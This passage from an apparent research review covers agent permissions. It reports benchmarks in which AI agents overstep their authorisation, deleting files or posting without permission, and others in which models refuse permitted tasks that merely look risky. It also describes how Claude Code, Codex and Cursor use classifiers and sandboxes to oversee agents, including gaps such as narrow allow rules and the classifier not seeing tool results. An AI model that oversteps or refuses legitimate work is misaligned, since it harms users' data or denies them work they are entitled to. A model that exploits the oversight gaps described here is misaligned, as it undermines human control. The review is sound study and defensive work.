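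The models might have avoided the need to ask by doing something milder than the proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it, but this seems to have been rare. Two reviewers from the author's laboratory examined a sample of the calls without knowing which model had made each one. They estimated that 94% and 96% of the calls to the proposed tool did materially the same thing as the proposed action.

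The reason for the drop in asking is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. A model that does the task has to come up with the action itself, answers in a different format, and isn't reminded that permission is an issue. Still, each model was more likely to call the tool in scenarios where it had more often chosen to act when asked only for its judgement.

### What happened after the user answered

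When a model ended a task by asking a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." and let it continue. Of 227 such exchanges with eight models, 120 began with a simple request for permission, and the model then called the tool in 117 of them (97.5%). That rate fell to 75% when the question also asked for a fact, 65% when it offered a choice, and 33% when it was about timing. "Yes" does not answer "Shall I send it now or on Monday?", so a person who approves such a question without reading it leaves the agent waiting or guessing.

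A separate study tested models from the same five families with written standing policies. In the 268 conversations where the simulated user said no, no model took the refused action. But the models sometimes asked again after the user said yes. In one small set of messaging tasks, the Claude model did this in 5 of 15 conversations and the GPT-OSS model in 9.

### Explicit rules

The models do much better when they have a written rule. Pochampally tested three of them on 96 cases that included a policy and all the relevant facts. For instance, a calendar policy might allow the assistant to move a meeting if every attendee is an employee and the meeting is not in a protected time slot. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. In the few wrong decisions, the models asked when they should have acted,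 because of details the policy did not mention, such as a legal hold.

The same models made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from a benchmark of customer service in online shops, whose policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to an order. They carried out the permitted actions with tools in both tests, so using tools doesn't by itself make a model ignore whether it has permission. The models seem to have difficulty working out what an unclear instruction allows. But these tests were easy, with complete facts and short rules, and the models scored too close to the maximum for the results to show why they asked less in the unclear scenarios.

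### Agents that do too much

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents whole tasks and counted how often they went beyond what the user wanted. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, is based on 44 documented cases of agents doing this. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there through the user's account. Each of the benchmark's 286 tasks has a list of actions that exceed the assignment. The sandbox did not block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. The agent could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions but offered no other information.

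Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and run it step by step. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting. Overall, it was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). The models overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

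Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong, because every task is based on a known failure and includes some pressure to repeat it. On the other hand, they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they may have missed other kinds of overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But an agent may ask more often in runs where the limits are easier to see, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevented the overstepping. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, whereas a hurried person might approve some.

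The instructions in *AuthorizationBench* at least make the assignment clear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the instructions vague. They took 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained development system or a shared one. The agents ran without asking for confirmation of each command.

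Across five combinations of model and harness, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is the figure given in the abstract. When agents acted, they did exactly what the user intended in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named a unique target, but in only 8.6% if the instruction was at its vaguest, as in "the old one". Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs), where mistakes could do more damage, as on contained ones (65.5%).

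The agents varied widely in how often they asked. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. The harness mattered too, since Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that complete a harmless request but also do things the user didn't ask for. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains two junk files, some project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. Across 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, but in 0.2–4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. Sonnet 4.6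 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands.

OpenHands still completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the others, excluding runs that timed out. The rule that flagged oversteps was somewhat too strict, since human reviewers confirmed about three-quarters of the flagged runs in a sample. Most of the doubtful cases involved one type of scenario.

The prompts also affect such results. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had consented to, and overstepped in 17.1% of runs when it did not. In the full benchmark, where other features also varied, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points. The follow-up study *SNARE* (2026) gives a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but it adapts scenarios to bring out overstepping, so the rate does not estimate how often this happens in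 ordinary use.

### Agents that hold back

An agent that never did anything would get full marks on a test that measured only overstepping. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should carry out one version and decline or ask about the other. The second version might leave out a necessary detail, contain contradictory evidence or include a tool that fails. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

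The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. If Gemini's errors on the two versions were independent and equally common, it would have handled about 77% of each correctly. Liu and colleagues also describe agents that stop too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some cancelled first and only then found and reported that no suitable seat was available.

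Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, found much stronger evidence of excess caution. They wrote four versions of each task, varying how risky it looked and, separately, whether the agent was allowed to do it. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%. For 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a matched pair was mishandling only the permitted task.

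Some of those failures could come from lack of skill, but results from an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B suggest that refusals explain many of them. It completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version. Its safety score on the forbidden tasks was lower, at 66.4% compared with 97.4%.

An agent can sometimes get better at both completing permitted tasks and avoiding forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small additional model that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far. Averaged over ten systems, this raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points. They tested it on tasks from their own benchmark, so the gains may not carry over fully to other work.

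According to Pochampally, SteerBench-Work (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) also found that models were too cautious. When judging proposed actions, they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

### Whether judging or acting explains the conflict

Models may be less careful when they carry out an action than when they judge it. The drop in asking fits this, as do the results on missing facts. In the *DelegationBench* scenarios that leave out a fact, all ten models judged that they should ask for it in all 600 trials, yet the coding agents often guessed when a target was unclear.

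The benchmarks as a whole don't divide that way, however.

| Source | What the models did | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Judged actions | Acted where annotators would not, for nine of ten models |
| Serdar and Mertayak | Judged actions | Held up authorised work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Overstepped in 19.2% of runs |
| Ji and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of runs |
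| Qu and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Overstepped in 0.2–27.7% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Often failed permitted tasks that looked risky |

Much of the remaining conflict probably arises because the studies differ in what makes an action forbidden. Yang and colleagues built their forbidden tasks from harmful requests and then disguised the harmful intent, so a model could do well by recognising harm. In the studies of overstepping, the user wants something legitimate and the agent adds a step that nobody authorised, such as archiving emails when asked only for suggestions. That step may be harmless. A model that looks for signs of harm would still take it, and would also refuse legitimate work that resembles an attack.

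Some results don't fit the explanation that signs of harm hold agents back. The agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped almost as often when the extra step was harmful as when it was harmless. When models judged *DelegationBench* scenarios, swapping a harmless word for a risky-sounding one changed the average act rate by only 1 to 10 points, while truly serious consequences changed it by up to 94. The risky-looking tasks in AgentBoundary contain much stronger cues than one alarming word, which may be why they had a larger effect.

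Asking the user can be the right answer in *DelegationBench*, but in AgentBoundary an agent that stops to check during a permitted task fails, because it has to complete the task to pass. Some of what looks like excess caution in AgentBoundary could therefore be reasonable requests for confirmation, especially when the action would be hard to undo.

The same harness can look safe in one study and unsafe in another. OpenHands had by far the lowest rates of overstepping in the study of coding agents by Qu and colleagues, but in AuthorizationBench it did about as badly as the other two, with all three harnesses having rates between 18.1% and 19.7%. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but they also differed in how the agent was controlled. OpenHands asked before continuing in Qu and colleagues' study, whereas nothing blocked the agent in AuthorizationBench, and the user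 heard about an action beforehand only if the agent chose to ask.

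## How permission settings work in deployed agents

A language model can only propose an action. The harness checks the proposal against the user's rules and settings, sometimes with the help of a second model, and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has all of these checks. Anthropic revises them often, and the details here are mostly from November 2026.

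Suppose a person starts Claude Code in their downloads folder and asks it to tidy up. The agent proposes the shell command `rm accounts.xlsx`, which would permanently delete what may be the only copy of their accounts. Whether the command runs depends on the permission rules, the permission mode and the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. In some modes it also depends on an action classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions in the person's place.

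### From asking every time to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked before almost any action that could change the computer. According to Anthropic's *Identity and Access Management*, as it stood in August 2025, the agent could read files freely but needed approval for shell commands and file edits. If the user chose "don't ask again", the approval was permanent for a shell command in that project, but lasted only until the end of the session for file edits. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 that these requests prevented users from starting a large task and leaving it to run. Some developers turned the checks off.

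Anthropic released auto mode that month as a preview for its Team plan. In this mode, a classifier makes most approval decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the change that day. Anthropic justified the change with evidence that people approve nearly every prompt and stop fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default for subscribers in most Claude apps the following week.

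By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode, in which the person approves most actions, is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law and for unattended runs started by a script. People who had already chosen another default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

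### Permission rules

The harness checks the user's own rules first. It starts with deny rules, which block a kind of action, then checks ask rules, which force a question, and then allow rules, which let the action run. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If the user has an ask rule for `rm` commands, Claude Code will ask before deleting the spreadsheet, even in auto mode.

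The harness enforces permission rules regardless of the model's judgment. An instruction such as "never delete spreadsheets" in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, influences what the agent tries to do but does not change what the harness permits.

People create most allow rules by answering a permission prompt. The prompt shows the command with a short description, and sometimes includes an option to stop asking about commands that begin the same way. If the person chooses that option, Claude Code saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

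In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, and restores them when the person leaves the mode. These include rules that let the agent run any shell command, start an interpreter such as Python with any command, run a package manager's scripts, or start subagents (further agents that take on part of the task). If these rules stayed active, the classifier would never check the commands that could do the most damage. Such rules are common. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who use its coding agent, Codex, allow every command that begins with "python".

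Narrower allow rules stay in force in auto mode. A rule for `rm` commands permits deleting files but not running arbitrary programs, so auto mode does not seem to set it aside, and the deletion would run without review. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* acknowledges that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through, and describes a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier but adds some delay.

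### The permission mode

If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens next. For the spreadsheet, with no sandbox in use, the outcomes are as follows.

| Mode | What runs without asking the person | What happens to `rm accounts.xlsx` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | Claude Code asks the person |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | It runs |
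| Plan | Reading and exploring, while the agent writes a plan for approval | The classifier reviews it, or Claude Code asks the person |
| Auto | Reading and file edits in the working folder, plus whatever the classifier approves | The classifier reviews it |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | It runs |

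In "accept edits" mode, the agent can delete files in the working folder as well as edit them, despite the mode's cautious-sounding name. Auto mode also lets edits in the folder skip the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can review these edits through version control, software that records every change to a project's files. A downloads folder is rarely under version control.

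In Manual mode, the person can attach a comment to their answer. If they refuse with a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working, but if they refuse without one, the agent usually stops. A comment attached to "yes" reaches the agent only after the command has run, so "yes, but keep a copy" would arrive too late to protect the spreadsheet.

### The sandbox

Rules and modes determine whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what it can do while running. The operating system enforces those limits on the command and any program it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default read most files on the computer but write only to the working folder, and it cannot use the network until someone approves the destination. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary because a compromised agent could send out private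 files without the network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access without the file limit.

The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but it would not protect the spreadsheet, because the file is in a folder where the agent is allowed to write and the sandbox does not distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. Under the auto-allow setting, commands that stay within the sandbox run without a prompt, so the agent could delete the file without asking, even in Manual mode.

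In auto mode, when a sandboxed command needs network access, for example to upload a spreadsheet, the agent has to name the websites or servers involved. The classifier reviews them together with the command, and if it approves, the sandbox opens those destinations for that one command. An allow rule cannot skip this review, because the rule covers only the command, not where the data goes.

### What the classifier looks for

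The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the person authorised it. It reads the person's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md. Claude Code leaves the agent's explanations out of its own requests to the classifier, so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them.

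A drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether it looked up that number or invented it. The classifier also cannot detect the error when the agent mistakes two reports for the same document and deletes one, because it receives the delete command but not the text that would reveal the mistake.

The March version worked in two stages. A fast first pass gave a one-word verdict and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the same material again, reasoning before it answered. Anthropic has since moved some of this review to its servers.

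Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for an agent that takes too much initiative or misjudges how far an action's effects will spread. It also covers an agent that planted instructions have hijacked, and one that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not see in practice. The default rules have the classifier block actions that:

- destroy things irreversibly or send private data out
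- weaken security, for example by turning off logging
- rely on code, accounts or services that the agent has no reason to trust
- skip a review or affect other people's work

By default the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project that were set up when the session began. Users and administrators can add trusted places by describing them in ordinary sentences. Anthropic also changes the defaults. In March the defaults blocked pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares, but they now allow it.

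The rules apply in a fixed order. Hard blocks come first, and nothing in the conversation can override them. Soft blocks cover destructive actions that might be legitimate. A listed exception can override a soft block, and so can a message in which the person specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

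The default blocked list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, so the classifier should stop `rm accounts.xlsx`. A request to "tidy up" does not name the file or the deletion. If the person writes "delete accounts.xlsx for good", the classifier can allow it, but it will normally block the next such deletion unless the person gave standing permission.

In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as consent to the action. It has no permission ledger of the kind Tang and colleagues propose, so it has to infer permission from the conversation.

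### Actions that auto mode never approves

By default, auto mode treats sending private code or secrets to an outside destination as a hard block, which the user cannot clear by agreeing in the conversation. To proceed, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard blocks.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, no allow rule can approve a command that the tool recognises as deleting the whole disk, the person's home folder or the working folder. In auto mode in a terminal, the person sees a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If they do not respond, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues with something else. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind without asking. At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, the action goes ahead if the person does not respond.

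### After a block

The agent can continue the task after a block. It receives the reason, usually the name of the rule, along with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. In the spreadsheet example, it could leave the file alone, move it to the trash or ask the person. The person gets a notification and can approve the blocked action, which lets the agent try it again.

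If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change either limit. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In a run with nobody to ask, the March version stopped the agent at this point. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working.

In auto mode, Claude Code also encourages the agent to keep going without clarification questions unless the user's request depends on one. The classifier can replace an approval request, but it cannot supply a missing fact. If the user asks the agent to delete "the old report" and the folder contains two, the classifier may stop the agent from deleting the wrong one, but it will not identify which one the user meant.

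### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for more access. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a setting in which a second agent answers those requests in the person's place. The second agent reviews only actions that need to cross a sandbox boundary, so commands that stay within the sandbox run without review. OpenAI released a new version around the start of August, so some details may have changed.

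The Codex reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier. It reads a condensed transcript that includes tool results and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it can judge a command whose effect depends on a file's contents. By Anthropic's reasoning, this extra evidence also exposes the reviewer to planted instructions and to the agent's own account of what it is doing.

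If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the person. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The person can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In Claude Code, someone who leaves auto mode can approve the action directly.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, first checks a user's list of allowed actions, then tries to run the command in a sandbox, and sends whatever is left to a classifier. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they wanted the classifier to be lenient when the stakes are low and cautious when the stakes are high, which is close to Horvitz's moving threshold. The classifier is a small model that can open files before deciding, because a command such as `python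 script.py` may be harmless or dangerous depending on the script. Gomes and McPeak also repeated test cases to find any that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others, which was usually a sign that the policy was unclear.

When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, the agent can try something else. If it decides that the action still makes sense, Cursor asks the person. The agent therefore chooses whether the person hears about the block. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns users to treat the feature as a convenience, not a security boundary.

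Claude Code's classifier should block deletion of the spreadsheet in auto mode. According to OpenAI's description, Codex would delete it without review because the file is in the workspace. Cursor would ask the person first if its separate protection against automatic file deletion is on.

Cursor and Codex have also moved away from asking about every action. Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" option on 22 May 2026, a week before Auto-review became the recommended default (Cursor, *Run Modes*). Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that in August OpenAI retired a Codex policy that prompted for every command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox. Earlier that month, OpenAI had added an option that hands approvals to the reviewer for a single run (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

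### Browsers and desktop applications

A browser agent has no project folder to limit its task, so designers set the limits by website instead. When Claude Code controls Chrome in auto mode, the classifier by default allows visits to addresses the user named and to trusted internal sites. It blocks actions that could send page content, cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in) or passwords to another site. Codex treats opening a new website as a request to cross a boundary, so the reviewer can approve it. In May, Codex still asked the user for permission to control a desktop application, even with Auto-review on.

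Claude's general-purpose apps also carry out office tasks for people who may be unfamiliar with shell commands. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced in September 2026 that users could hand over a task and keep "the final say". Under the default setting as of October, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another way to do what was blocked.

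| Setting | Who decides | On what signal | After a refusal | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The person | The command and a short description | The agent continues with the person's comment, or stops if there is none | The user, within the organisation's limits |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The user's rules, then the classifier | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md | The agent tries another way; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The user; administrators can set the default or turn auto mode off |
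| Claude Code controlling Chrome, auto mode | The classifier | Whether the user named or trusts the site, and whether data could leave it | As for auto mode | As for auto mode |
| Codex, Auto-review (May 2026) | The sandbox, then the reviewer | A condensed transcript with tool results | The agent finds a safer way or asks; the turn ends after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in 50 | The user, but the organisation's settings take precedence |
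| Cursor, Auto-review | The allowed list, then the sandbox, then the classifier | The user's request, written instructions and files | The agent tries another way or has Cursor ask the person | The user, but team settings take precedence |

### What the settings leave out

A saved allow rule in Claude Code records much less than the ledger in Tang and colleagues' survey would. It includes no purpose or end date, so if a person approves all `rm` commands while clearing out old installers, the rule also lets the agent delete a spreadsheet next month. The rule matches the text of a command, which Anthropic warns is a fragile way to limit what the command does. The classifier can take purpose into account, but it doesn't check actions that such a rule allows.

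Permission that a person gives or withholds in conversation may not last the whole session. If someone says "Don't delete anything until I've looked," the classifier will enforce the instruction, but Claude Code does not store it as a rule. Claude Code condenses older messages in long sessions to save space, and the instruction can be lost in the process. Anthropic advises people who need a firm guarantee to write an ask or deny rule.

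Someone who wants to overrule a block may also have little information. The notice gives the tool and the reason but not the command, and the list of recent denials describes shell commands in the agent's own words. The person deciding whether the classifier was wrong therefore first sees the agent's description, which Claude Code withholds from the classifier.

Answering a prompt about one action can also change the rule for later ones. Some of Claude Code's prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" beside the ordinary "Yes". In Cursor, a pre-ticked box on an approval prompt switched the user's general setting to Auto-review when they clicked "Run". A user who had chosen a stricter mode objected in the forum thread *Run mode not respected*. Cursor conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent and said that unticking the box once would keep it unticked.

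Products differ in whether individual users can loosen an organisation's policy. Claude Code combines an administrator's classifier rules with each developer's own, so a developer's exception can override an administrator's soft block, but not a hard block or a deny rule. In Cursor, the team configuration replaces the user's instructions.

All of these settings record what the user permits. If the agent is about to email Maria a colleague's salary, Claude Code's classifier should block the message unless the user has authorised this disclosure in their own words. If they have, the message goes out without anyone asking the colleague.

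## How people answer approval requests and set autonomy

Claude Code users can reduce approval requests by switching to a looser permission mode or saving a broad allow rule, and many do so as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked before most actions by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

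Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between one stop and the next. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Their reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to go on alone. Correcting an agent's misunderstanding of a bug is different from stopping it before it deletes a database. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction in any permission mode.

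The comparison is partly between different kinds of people, because users with 750 sessions probably differed from the average beginner from the start. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so those users had averaged about five sessions a day.

Claude Code also limited its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or to get approval or confirmation (11%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

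How much autonomy people grant seems to depend more on the person than on the type of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining 70% may include developers' judgements about particular activities as well as noise, so the survey does not show that developers ignore the type of work. Still, 39% of them gave agents a high degree of autonomy on security work, not far below the 53% who did so for testing.

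### What approval rates show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that people are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

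Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a plan because they want the steps in a different order, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command. To measure how closely people read requests, researchers have to know which ones people should have refused.

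The 97% also excludes actions that users approved in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python that are nearly as broad. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with such a broad rule could be about a quarter or about half. It also reports that the share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

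### The planted command

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved.

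The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 harmful proposed commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would therefore have stopped only 943 commands and let 110 through.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so some of the decline may come from differences in who was still being tested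 by then.

Even the early rate is very low, but it may understate how careful people are in their own work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a command that would wipe a real computer may not seem alarming in a temporary environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Anthropic also built the classifier, commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its product. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%. In March, Anthropic had found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

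The same March tests included a harder set of 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so people had already stopped some of these actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

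### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on would score 7. The model also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

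Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged, say, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer.

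Users also chose their own mode during those months. In March, Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for work on production databases, where a mistake scores 7 or more. That would raise the manual figure even if both modes were equally safe. The tester study is better evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

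### Why people stop reading

Many developers say they don't read every permission request carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share that Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that checking everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

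Most respondents said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they were more careful with unexpected requests. If people did this reliably, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6% of the planted commands. Perhaps people do look harder at requests that seem risky, but after many routine prompts they no longer read enough of each one to notice the risk.

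Reading a request does not always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed to make an informed decision (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a script does not show what the script does. Because the analysis covers only cases of harm, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

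Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The kind of action mattered somewhat. For example, 21% often approved reading passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or connected tools.

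Developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could reach. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

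Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four of the more dangerous kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. They may just be more careful people, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which a shell command often does not.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 responses. They discarded many because people or bots had completed them implausibly fast.

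### Rules and assistants that reduce the number of requests

People could also make some decisions once, in advance, instead of answering the same request repeatedly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in an independent, preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

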